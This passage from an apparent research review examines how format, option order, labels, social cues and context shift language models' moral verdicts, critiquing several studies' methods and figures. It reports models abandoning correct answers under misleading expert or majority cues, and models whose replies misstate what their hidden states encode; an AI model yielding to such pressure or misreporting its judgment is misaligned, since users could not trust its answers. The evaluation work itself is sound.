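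Cheung and colleagues also found a strong *omission bias*, a preference for leaving things as they are. When helping others required a change of course, both the models and people chose to help about half the time. When helping only required carrying on as before, people still chose it about half the time, but the models chose it 99.25% of the time. This bias could be coherent, since many moral theories judge acts more strictly than omissions. But no moral theory would justify answering "no" both to leaving the meeting and to staying in it.

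The bias towards "no" may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases. The version without that training showed neither, and nor did Centaur, a version that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This is some evidence that the bias towards "no" is separate from what the model learned about morality, but a model that answered at random would also show no bias on average.

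### Stance and pull

Reversing a question can show that the format affects the answer, but not which part of the format is responsible. Huang points out that a yes/no answer combines a verdict, a word and a position in the prompt. A model that answers "no" after "Answer only with yes or no" may be rejecting the act, or it may tend to produce the word "no" or to choose the last option.

Huang's study keeps the text of each dilemma fixed and changes only the question. Each dilemma has two courses of action. The first breaks a moral rule or does harm for the greater good, and the second follows the rule. The questions ask whether the model approves of the first course or opposes it, and each starts a new conversation.

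Suppose a colleague is in hospital, a customer urgently needs a file, and the only copy is in the colleague's inbox. Nobody can ask for permission. A model answers "yes" 90% of the time to "Do you approve of opening the inbox?" and 70% of the time to "Do you oppose opening the inbox?" Let p₊ be the probability that it supports opening the inbox when "yes" expresses support, and p₋ the same probability when "no" expresses support. Then p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and Huang's two formulas give:

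- Stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2
- Pull of the format: b = p₊ − p₋ = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

Both numbers run from −1 to 1. The stance is mildly in favour, equivalent to supporting the act 60% of the time, and the pull towards "yes" is three times as large. Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model strongly approves, or, if they asked only the second, that it disapproves.

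The pull also equals the sum of the two "yes" probabilities minus 1 (0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6), which is the excess measured in the earlier test of "permitted" and "forbidden". If support means judging the act permitted, the answers in that test about a colleague's private email give p₊ = 0.21 and p₋ = 0.10, so the pull is 0.11 and the stance is −0.69. The model clearly judges the act not permitted, despite the small excess.

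The formulas limit how strong a stance this method can measure. Since z + b = 2p₊ − 1 and z − b = 2p₋ − 1 must both lie between −1 and 1, the sizes of z and b add up to at most 1. A pull of 0.9 therefore limits the stance to between −0.1 and 0.1. With a pull that strong, a stance near zero may mean that the model is undecided, or only that the method cannot measure a stronger view.

### Separating the word from its position

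Huang asks each pair of questions twice, once with "yes or no" and once with "no or yes", to separate the answer word from its position. The table below shows how this might look for the inbox, with invented numbers in the second row.

| Order in the prompt | p₊ | p₋ | Stance z | Pull b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "no or yes" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The stance is the same in both rows, and so is the effect of a pull towards the word "yes". A pull towards the first option favours "yes" in the first row and "no" in the second. Half the sum of the pulls in the two rows therefore gives the effect of the word, (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4, and half the difference gives the effect of position, (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

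Huang applied this method to ten models in 23 configurations, meaning combinations of a model and a reasoning setting. The largest apparent bias belonged to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, at −0.91 when "yes" came first. A pull that strong means that the model answered "no" at least 91% of the time, on average, to "Do you approve?" and also to "Do you oppose?" The word accounted for −0.70 of it and the position for −0.21. (These figures come from incomplete data, because Huang's software could read only 81% of this configuration's replies as a yes or a no.)

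The order of the answer options can even affect whether a model looks coherent. Huang gave Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs of questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues. The questions in each pair asked about opposite courses of action. Haiku answered "yes" to one and "no" to the other only 6% of the time with "yes or no" at the end of the prompt, but 67% of the time with "no or yes".

One objection is that "approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites, since a neutral person can honestly say no to both. Huang replies that models nearly always take a side when they answer freely, and that their tendency to answer "no" largely disappears when letters replace the words "yes" and "no". The second point is stronger, because a neutral judge should give the negative answer to both questions whatever the labels. "Permitted" and "forbidden" avoid the problem, and are the better pair for a study of duty.

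### Attachment to the affirmative verdict

Balancing the order of the options doesn't separate the word "yes" from the affirmative verdict it expresses. Huang separates them with prompts such as "'A' for yes or 'B' for no", and independently varies whether the question uses "approve" or "oppose", which letter means yes, and which option comes first, giving eight prompts for each dilemma.

Score each answer +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negative. The plain average of the eight scores measures *verdict attachment*, the tendency to affirm whatever the question asks. To measure the stance, reverse the sign of the scores for "oppose" before averaging. The pull of the letter comes from reversing the signs where B means yes, and the pull of position from reversing them where the negative option comes first. Each simple strategy then affects only one of the four measures:

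| A model that always... | Verdict attachment | Stance | Pull towards A | Pull towards first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports the act | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gives the affirmative answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chooses A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| chooses the first option | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was only +0.04, so its many "no" answers did not come from a general tendency to reject. But the letters introduced a pull of −0.40, which means that the model favoured B. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, likewise found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices. They conclude that some earlier claims about those choices no longer stand. Any labels therefore need to be balanced, as does the order of the options when a model ranks values.

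GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its apparent yes/no bias was only −0.08, but its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest of any configuration. It gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, whereas a coherent judge would give it exactly half the time across matched questions. The result held with other labels, including numerals and plus and minus signs.

Huang concludes that newer models can have a large bias that flipped questions cannot reveal. This is puzzling, because a model that tends to affirm should say "yes" to both "approve" and "oppose", which a flipped question would detect. Luna's near-zero result must mean either that a bias against the word "yes" cancels the tendency to affirm, or that this tendency appears only when the prompt uses labels such as letters.

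A follow-up experiment in Huang's supplement also makes the result look less general. Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared in the yes/no questions. The original result therefore depends partly on how the question is reversed.

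### Clear cases can hide a bias

A model's average bias also depends on which cases it judges. Format matters most when a model is nearly undecided, and hardly at all when it is close to certain. Huang describes this with a curve:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's stance on a case, measured from ratings and running from −1 to 1, m is the model's susceptibility to the format, and s is the width of the zone in which its answers are mixed. If m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, then for an evenly balanced case (θ = 0), p₊ is 0.82 and p₋ is 0.18, so the pull is 0.64. For a case with θ = 0.9, both probabilities are above 0.95 and the pull is only 0.04, even though the model is equally susceptible.

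Near-zero biases in Huang's results therefore have different explanations. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and was still almost unaffected by the answer word, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curves suggest that word and position both affect it, in opposite directions. Consistent answers on a test of duty made up of murders and thefts would also be weak evidence of robustness, because models can answer such cases consistently without being robust.

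Huang also tested Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas. The average pull towards "no" was −0.49, compared with −0.40 in the original set, so it was not specific to the original dilemmas. However, the curve fitted to the original dilemmas poorly predicted the pull on individual new ones, with a correlation of 0.20. To measure the model's stance on a particular case, an investigator therefore has to balance the question format for that case rather than subtract an average bias.

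Reasoning before answering reduces some of these effects. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank by 0.70. At high reasoning effort, Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but its apparent bias barely changed. Requests for low effort often had no effect, and Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of such trials. Studies should therefore report how much a model reasoned as well as the chosen setting.

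### Ratings and free answers

If yes/no questions distort a model's judgment, an investigator can ask for ratings instead. Huang has the model rate both courses of action on scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, where "acceptable" is sometimes the high end and sometimes the low end. The stance θ is the difference between the two ratings after conversion to a common scale from 0 to 1. If opening the inbox scores 0.7 and leaving it closed scores 0.5, θ is 0.2.

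Estimates of θ varied much less across equivalent forms than yes/no answers did. Their typical spread was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the configuration, while pulls in the yes/no questions reached 0.91. Some of this stability probably comes from the subtraction, which cancels out a tendency to rate everything highly, whereas a tendency to answer "yes" counts as bias in a yes/no test.

The subtraction also discards information that a study of duty needs. If the model rates both opening the inbox and leaving it closed as fully acceptable, θ is zero and opening it is optional. θ is also zero if the model rates both as completely unacceptable, which indicates a conflict of duties. An investigator should therefore report both ratings as well as the difference.

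Huang treats "acceptable", "right" and "should" as equivalent wordings of the rating question. The choice among them accounted for 44.6% of the variation across rating forms, while the numerical scale accounted for 2 to 3%. But the words can call for different answers. If a friend lent you a car, it is acceptable either to buy them dinner or not to, and a model might still reasonably say that you should. Some of what Huang counts as inconsistency may therefore be a correct distinction between what is permitted and what someone should do.

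Free answers remove the scale and the labels. Models wrote what they would do in each dilemma, and two other models classified the decision. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and in those answers they always agreed on which course the model had chosen. The stance from these answers had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the balanced yes/no questions and the ratings. Even Sonnet 4.5, with its large bias, had a correlation of 0.84 between ratings and free answers, so its views of the dilemmas were fairly steady, though its yes/no answers mostly hid them.

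A high correlation shows that a model ranks the dilemmas similarly in both formats, but it could be more lenient in one than in the other. The free-text questions also asked what the model would do, which does not show whether it thinks the alternative is forbidden. This is still the best evidence that many models keep their stance when the format changes, whatever that implies about their internal states.

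A model's stance can be stable but unusual, so disagreement with other models should not count against its coherence. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash gave the rule-breaking course a stance of +0.99, while the other models averaged −0.67. Huang checked Gemini's answers and found that its ratings, reasons and free-text decisions all supported sacrificing some people for the greater good.

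### Retelling the same story

Huang did not change the stories, but real users describe the same conflict in different ways. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from *Am I the Asshole?* and rewrote them with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict.

Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered the verdict 7.5% of the time, about as often as having the model judge the same text again. Changes in point of view altered it 24.3% of the time. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under the small edits but not under a change in point of view. Verdicts were least stable where repeated runs already disagreed, as expected from Huang's curve.

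The "point of view" changes involved more than replacing "I" with "she". One of the two versions stayed in the first person but dropped the forum's special language and ended with "Am I at fault?" The other called the narrator "the main person". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say they tailored the evaluation prompts to each presentation, so differences in the task may explain part of the effect. Task format had a larger influence than any rewriting of the story.

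Some sensitivity to the narrator is also reasonable. A first-person narrator has an interest in the verdict, so a careful reader may suspect that the account leaves things out. A third-person account can read more like established fact. The models seem to have responded to such cues, since statements like "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often led them to blame the narrator more. A better test would tell the model where the account came from and change only the pronouns.

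### When other people disagree

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models change their moral answers when told that experts or most people favour one option. They gave nine models factual questions and moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, each with two options, and collected 972,000 responses to prompts that included such a cue. The cues supported either the benchmark's answer (helpful) or the other option (misleading).

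Kim and Flanigan's main measure, A, is the rate at which models corrected wrong answers after helpful cues, divided by the rate at which they abandoned right answers after misleading cues. It averaged 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can tell helpful cues from misleading ones on factual questions but follow both blindly on moral ones.

The moral half of this conclusion is weak, because the models' original moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-4o scored 48.6%. When a model's answers are unrelated to the answer key, "helpful" and "misleading" cues both support whichever option the model did not choose. The two rates should then be about equal, and A about 1, even if the model has firm moral views. Scores this low also suggest a problem with the labels or with how the questions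 were converted into two-option form.

Kim and Flanigan checked whether low confidence or disagreement among models explained the result. When models gave their first answer a probability above 0.9, they still changed it more often on moral questions (41.2%) than on factual ones (19.3%). These checks make it less likely that the moral questions were just harder, but they do not correct the answer key.

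The experiment is more useful as a measure of how far social cues move a model. After strong cues, GPT-4o gave up its moral answer 13 to 15% of the time, and GPT-4o mini did so 62 to 68% of the time. If a cue that agrees with the first answer never changes it, Huang's formula for the pull gives roughly 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for GPT-4o mini. This calculation doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, and it shows differences between models that the 37% average hides. In two of the nine models, misleading cues changed factual answers more often than moral ones, although the paper's text reports the opposite for all nine.

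Changing an answer because experts disagree with it can be rational, though philosophers dispute how far people should defer to others on moral questions. But a coherent judge would give an expert's opinion more weight in doubtful cases than in clear ones, and would treat similar experts alike whichever option they favoured. When Kim and Flanigan told models to ignore outside opinion, the models resisted helpful and misleading cues about equally. Asking the models to reason first made them follow both kinds of cue more often.

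### Changes that should and should not matter

An investigator therefore needs to decide before running a test which changes would justify a new verdict.

| Change | Should a coherent judge's answer change? |
|---|---|
| "Yes or no" becomes "no or yes", or A/B becomes 1/2 | No |
| "Is it permitted?" becomes "Is it forbidden?" | The word should reverse and the verdict should stay the same |
| "Is it permitted?" becomes "Is it required?" | It may, because an optional act is permitted but not required |
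| An irrelevant detail such as the weather changes | No |
| The narrator admits to having done the same thing before | It may, because this is new evidence about the narrator's conduct |
| The story changes from first to third person | Slightly, if the change affects how far the judge should trust the account |
| Most of the narrator's friends disagree with the narrator | Slightly, and mainly in doubtful cases |
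| An act becomes an omission with the same result | It may, if the judge holds that doing harm is worse than allowing it |
| The judge explains its reasons before giving a verdict | Sometimes, because thinking can correct a mistake |

For the colleague's inbox, a basic version of Huang's test would need twelve prompts. Four ask for yes or no, using each of "permitted" and "forbidden" in both orders. The other eight ask for a letter and also vary which letter means yes. The investigator should run each prompt several times, since a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. When Huang repeated prompts days later, Luna gave the same answer 85.6% of the time. The investigator should also ask the model to rate both opening the inbox and leaving it closed.

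If the yes/no prompts, the letters and the ratings all point the same way, and by more than repetition alone would explain, a researcher can report a stance on the case. If they disagree, she should report that, because an average would attribute to the model a view it may not have.

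## Testing whether judgments fit together across cases

A model can have a firm stance on every case even though its stances don't fit together. Suppose it judges reading a colleague's email to be worse than lying to a customer, lying to the customer worse than missing a deadline, and missing the deadline worse than reading the email. Each answer may stay the same however the question is formatted, but no single scale of wrongness could produce all three, because reading the email would have to be worse than itself. Decision theorists call judgments *transitive* if they contain no such cycles. Two of the eight possible ways to answer the three questions are cycles, so a model that answered each question at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

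### Fitting a scale to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for cycles in models' preferences. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes was below 1%. Smaller models produced more cycles.

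They then fitted a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the model values it. The value of an outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.18, the model should prefer the first with probability Φ(0.6/0.6) = 0.84. The fitted numbers also predicted choices that the researchers had held back, more accurately for larger models. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models.

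The results on open-ended questions are the most relevant here, because a scale fitted to answers in one format predicted answers in another. The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence, because most pairs of outcomes on the list differ enormously, and almost any tendency to prefer the better one would put them in order. The questions were also about which state of the world the model would prefer, not about anyone's duty, so a general scale from better to worse would be enough to pass.

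### More of the same reason

A harder test changes the options in a way that should have a predictable effect. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reason that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder. One ladder, shown in slides of the same title from the researchers' lab, MINT, is built around "A human is happy for ten minutes". Its lowest rung is a faint flicker of contentment, and its highest is a happiness more intense than the person has ever felt.

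A second model, GPT-5.5, checked the 146 ladders, and 100 passed. The tested models also agreed with the order of the rungs, choosing the higher of two rungs on the same ladder 97.3% of the time on average.

The researchers then compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a seven-point curve showing how often the model chose each rung. A coherent model's curve should never fall. On average, only 59.5% of curves passed this test. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid had to choose between human happiness and saving one alligator, it chose happiness less often when the happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and less often at the top rung than at the one below it.

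The three sizes of GPT-5.4 all did better when they could reason before answering:

| GPT-5.4 model | Curves that never fall: no reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a significant rising trend: no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Reasoning seems to matter more than size here, since Nano with reasoning beat Standard without it. Mini beat the larger Standard both with and without reasoning, which goes against Mazeika and colleagues' view that coherence grows with scale. But turning reasoning on lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

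### Dips and flat curves

A measured curve can fall by chance. If a model is indifferent between the alligator and every rung of the happiness ladder, and chooses at random, its true curve is flat at 0.5. But with 20 trials per rung the measured rates will vary, and all seven would come out in a non-falling order less than twice in a thousand attempts. The test also fails a curve for a dip of any size. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 counts as a failure, although the model still clearly prefers the ladder statement both times and there is no cycle.

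Ajayi and colleagues answer this worry with two measures of trend. The first fits a steadily rising or falling curve to the seven points and calculates how much of the variation the curve explains (0.932 on average, where 1 is a perfect fit). The second, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, uses the individual trials to check whether choices rise with the rungs more than expected by chance, which they did in 77.2% of curves.

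They also tested whether the rungs help to predict unseen choices. For each ladder they fitted

P(model chooses the rung) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ)

to 80% of the comparisons, where t is the rung's number, β is the effect of moving up one rung, and γ allows for some fixed statements being harder to beat than others. With α and γ at zero and β at 0.8, the model would choose the middle rung half the time and the top rung 92% of the time. The researchers then took pairs of held-back trials, one in which the model had chosen the rung and one in which it had not. The formula gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time, against 66.4% when they shuffled the rungs. This is good evidence that the models respond to the ladders, though a held-back comparison always came from a ladder that the formula had already seen. A harder test would hold back whole ladders.

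This evidence doesn't show that the dips are real, since a noisy rising trend would also have dips. In their supplement, Ajayi and colleagues describe a more direct check that simulates new trials from the observed rates and counts how often the simulated curves never fall. They also set the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model nearly always repeat its answer to an identical prompt. That should remove much of the noise, but it weakens the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which treats 20 nearly identical answers as independent evidence.

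The opposite problem is that flat curves can pass too easily. A model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score, because each pair appeared equally often in both orders and the model would therefore choose the ladder statement in exactly half the trials at every rung. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of curves that never fall (80.1%) but the lowest share with a significant rising trend (58.0%), and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curve as notably flat. Reasoning also reduced the share of rising trends in all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of their improvement may therefore come from firmer answers that don't depend on the rung, rather than from better-ordered values.

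Two further conclusions look weak for similar reasons. MINT takes the 10.1% score of GLM-4.5 Base, a model without later training, as strong support for the view that such models are mixtures of many characters. But the researchers scored this model by its exact log-probabilities, which almost never tie, so tiny dips may explain part of the low score. Ajayi and colleagues also argue that models are least coherent on topics where people disagree, such as religion and personal freedom, but only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom remained after their checks.

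The method could still be very useful for studying duty. Suppose an investigator strengthens the reason for opening the inbox of a colleague who can't be reached. These numbers are invented:

| Reason for opening the inbox | Permitted | Obligatory |
|---|---|---|
| A customer is curious about an old order | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A customer would like a file by next week | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| A customer will lose a contract without the file today | 0.88 | 0.35 |
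| A hospital needs the file today to treat a patient | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The numbers in both columns should hold steady or rise from one case to the next, and the model should judge the act permissible no later than it judges it obligatory. A single scale of goodness with two cut-offs could also produce this pattern, so the test needs a second series of cases in which opening the inbox does increasing harm to the person who opens it. If she would lose her job, she may no longer be obliged to open it, but she may still be allowed to. A model that lowered both numbers together would seem to be tracking how good the act is overall.

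### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) come closer to duty in *Do large language models rank moral values?* because they ask models which of two acts is morally worse. The acts violate seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They made six blocks of seven acts, from more to less severe, and gave five models every pair within a block in both orders. This produced 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model, or 60 sets in all. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly, which avoided noise from repeated sampling.

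In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that the model favoured the higher-ranked violation at least half the time in every pair. Only 8 sets fitted a decisive ranking, in which the model did so at least 90% of the time in every pair. Six of those 8 came from GPT-5.2.

These results are better than they may sound, because a model that settled 21 pairs by coin toss would produce a ranking only 0.24% of the time. Wasson and colleagues list every cycle they found, and 15 of the 24 failed sets had only one cycle among their 35 possible trios. Changing one answer in each of those 15 sets would have produced a consistent ranking.

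Presentation order disrupted the rankings much more. Reversing the order of the two acts in each pair changed the ranking (or the list of cycles) in 26 of 30 cases. Even GPT-5.2, the most stable model, gave the same result in only three of its six blocks. In one block, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel as the worst of the seven. With the order reversed, it ranked her as less bad than a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

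A model can produce a transitive ranking just by favoring one position in each pair. If a list of acts runs from A to G and the earlier act always comes first, a model that always answers "1" will rank the acts decisively from A to G, and in exactly the opposite order when the pairs are reversed. Grok's only decisive ranking reversed almost completely in this way. Passing a transitivity test in one order is therefore poor evidence of a moral ranking.

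Mazeika and colleagues explain order effects more charitably, suggesting that a model forced to choose may always pick "A" to express indifference. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Their utility functions also predicted choices better when they averaged the two orders. Indifference explains close comparisons well, but it would be odd for a model to be indifferent between the squirrel and the bake sale, which human raters scored 3.2 and 1.9 for wrongness on a five-point scale.

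All five models answered without reasoning, so Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the rankings more stable. Their results are also better evidence of how models rank particular acts than of how they rank principles. In every block, people rated the violation of physical care as more severe than the violation of loyalty, so a model that ranked care first may have been ranking the acts by severity.

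### A ranking made by averaging

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models suddenly had a clean ranking. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. Averaging can create such a ranking from sets that have none, as these invented probabilities show:

| Probability of judging... | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| harm worse than unfairness | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
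| unfairness worse than disloyalty | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| harm worse than disloyalty | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In set 1, the model judges harm worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than harm. In set 2, the cycle runs the other way. Neither set can be ranked because of these cycles, but the average puts harm first, unfairness second and disloyalty third. Wasson and colleagues call this an *aggregation artifact*.

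They report that the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets, but in their results GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave in the fourth block, in both orders. The claim holds for the other three models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fits a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 sets does.

Averaging over the two orders is still useful because it removes the effect of position from the estimate of a stance, as Huang's method showed for single cases. But averaging over different acts may produce a ranking that the model never applies to anything. Wasson and colleagues average over both at once, so it isn't clear which step created the rankings. It would be better to average the two orders within each block and then test the six blocks separately. The researchers have published the probabilities, so anyone could do this.

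### When context changes the verdict

A coherent model should change its verdict in response to some changes to a case. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as a rule against killing or breaking the law. In the basic version, 19 of the 22 models typically followed the rule. The researchers then added either an explicit statement of the good that breaking the rule would do, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship with the person affected. Most of the shifts made rule-breaking 5 to 15 percentage points more likely.

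The three additions bear on coherence differently. One makes the person saved your own child instead of a stranger, which may give you a stronger reason to smuggle the medicine, since many moral views recognise special duties to family. The other two mostly draw attention to facts that the basic story already implied, so a judge who had considered those facts properly the first time would have little reason to change the verdict.

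Sauter and Schirmer didn't test morally irrelevant additions as a control, so part of the shift might come from simply adding text. Longer stories might push answers towards 50–50, which would look like a shift towards rule-breaking in models that usually follow rules. If so, the strictest models should have moved the most. If each model moved a fifth of the way to 0.5, one that started at 0.10 would reach 0.18, while one that started at 0.40 would reach only 0.42. But the researchers found that the size of the shift didn't depend on how strict a model was to begin with.

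The shifts were also significant in 21 of 24 combinations of a moral rule and a type of addition. This suggests that the models respond to similar considerations across many kinds of cases, as they would if they had a stable normative model. The evidence would be stronger if the study had also included additions that favour following the rule, such as a promise to do so, and these had shifted judgments in the other direction, as a coherent normative model would predict.

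People's judgments also shift. In a survey of 132 people, relationships had the largest effect (12 points) and explicit consequences the smallest (8 points), whereas consequences had the largest average effect on the models. This difference shows how models weigh reasons compared with people, but it doesn't make either incoherent.

### Does morality have to fit together?

A deeper objection to all these tests is that a good moral judge might fail them. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values and that they can conflict with no common measure to settle the conflict. If two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken. But truthfulness may require you to tell a friend something that kindness requires you to keep quiet, and on the pluralist view both claims can be correct. You then have to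 judge which matters more in this situation, and the claim you override still leaves you with regret or a reason to apologise.

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, the *Nature* paper that May co-wrote, also treat moral pluralism as a challenge for testing. Wasson and colleagues cite their argument that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments at once. Such a model might rank loyalty above fairness under one set and below it under another, and testers who expected a single ranking would wrongly judge it incoherent.

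Pluralism can explain some of the results. Principles need not rank the same way in every block, since loyalty may matter more in one situation than in another. A better version of an option may also sometimes fail to win. If ten minutes of happiness and the life of an alligator have no common measure, making the happiness slightly more intense may not settle the choice. But then the model would choose happiness about as often as before, and it is harder to explain why more happiness would make the model choose it less often.

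The idea of several outlooks is also testable. Suppose a model draws on a different ranking each time it answers. If the model always judges harm worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disloyalty, then every ranking it draws on must put harm above disloyalty, so the model should always judge harm worse than disloyalty. If it does so only half the time, no mixture of rankings can explain its answers. Wasson and colleagues applied the general version of this test, and only 13 of their 60 sets passed.

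Pluralism can't excuse the effect of presentation order either, because mentioning an act second doesn't make it worse under any moral outlook. Haas and colleagues define moral competence as producing appropriate outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations, and the order of two sentences isn't one. A pluralist could fairly reply that when two acts are about equally bad, picking the first is a harmless way to break the tie. But Wasson and colleagues' prompt allowed only a number as an answer, so the models couldn't properly report a tie. If a new version offered "neither is worse" as a third option, order effects caused by indifference should mostly disappear. Any that remained for pairs like the squirrel and the bake sale would be much harder to defend.

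## What answers alone can show about the inside of a model

If a model passed every test so far, its answers would respect the deontic square, its stances would stay the same when the format changed, and its judgments would be consistent across cases. A single internal state behind all the answers would explain this, but it isn't the only possible explanation. It is no safer to infer from inconsistent answers that the model has no such state.

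### Two systems with identical answers

A system could answer every question about an act in two steps. It would first classify the act as obligatory, optional or forbidden, then apply a short rule for the question's format. For a forbidden act, it would answer "no" to "Is it permitted?", "yes" to "Is it forbidden?", and "1" to a request for a rating. If s(x) is the status of act x and rₖ is the rule for format k, the system's answer is rₖ(s(x)).

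A second system has a complete procedure gₖ for each format instead of a common first step, and no procedure uses another's results. An engineer could build this system from the first by copying the status calculation five times and attaching one copy to each of the five formats. Then gₖ(x) = rₖ(s(x)) for every case, so the two systems give the same answers to every possible question in these formats. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to examine their internals, for example by damaging the status calculation behind the ratings. In the second system only the ratings would go wrong, while in the first all the answers would.

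Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, because the evidence fits two hypotheses equally well. That doesn't make them equally probable. Training isn't designed to produce exact copies of a procedure, and procedures learned from different texts would probably disagree somewhere, most likely on cases or in formats unlike those texts. To handle a sixth format, the first system would also need only one more short rule, while the second would need a whole new procedure.

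A model's answers in an unfamiliar format are better evidence of whether it has a coherent internal model of duty and permission than its answers in familiar ones, provided that more than the vocabulary is new. If the prompt explains that "zorp" means "forbidden", a system can swap the words and answer as usual, with or without such an internal model. It would be harder to prepare a system without one to find the mistake in a colleague's draft of the office rules, where one rule lets staff read each other's private email.

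### A right answer that the reply misstates

A study of non-moral questions suggests that a model can answer wrongly even when the right answer can be read from its hidden states. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters 80 yes/no questions about cause and effect. The evidence in each prompt contradicted common sense, for example by describing a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models answered only 35 to 52.5% of the questions correctly. But a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, recovered the answer that the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time in every model.

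Ding and Zhang checked for several flaws. The correct answers were split almost evenly between yes and no, so a habit of favoring one answer doesn't explain the low scores. They also trained a control probe on shuffled answers, and it scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower than the real one. But the control still scored between 61 and 70%, when guessing would score about half, so some of the real probe's success may come from its own flexibility.

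The prompt states the evidence, so the hidden state may record what the prompt says without the model having drawn any conclusion from it. Ding and Zhang therefore tested whether the model uses the direction they had found. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, erasing that direction removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for a question and for the same question with cause and effect reversed. Erasing a random direction had almost no effect. But pushing the hidden state along the direction they had found changed the accuracy of the yes/no answers by at most 2.5 points, so the direction matters to the model's processing but doesn't control the reply by itself.

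Something similar could happen with norms. If a prompt describes a household whose members have all agreed to open each other's mail, a model might represent internally that opening it is permitted there, yet still answer "no" when asked whether it is allowed, because "no" is the usual answer. In a black-box study, this would count as a failure to grasp permission. The case would only partly support the claim that the model has a stable normative model, because its answer wouldn't depend on that internal representation.

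### Choosing an option before choosing its letter

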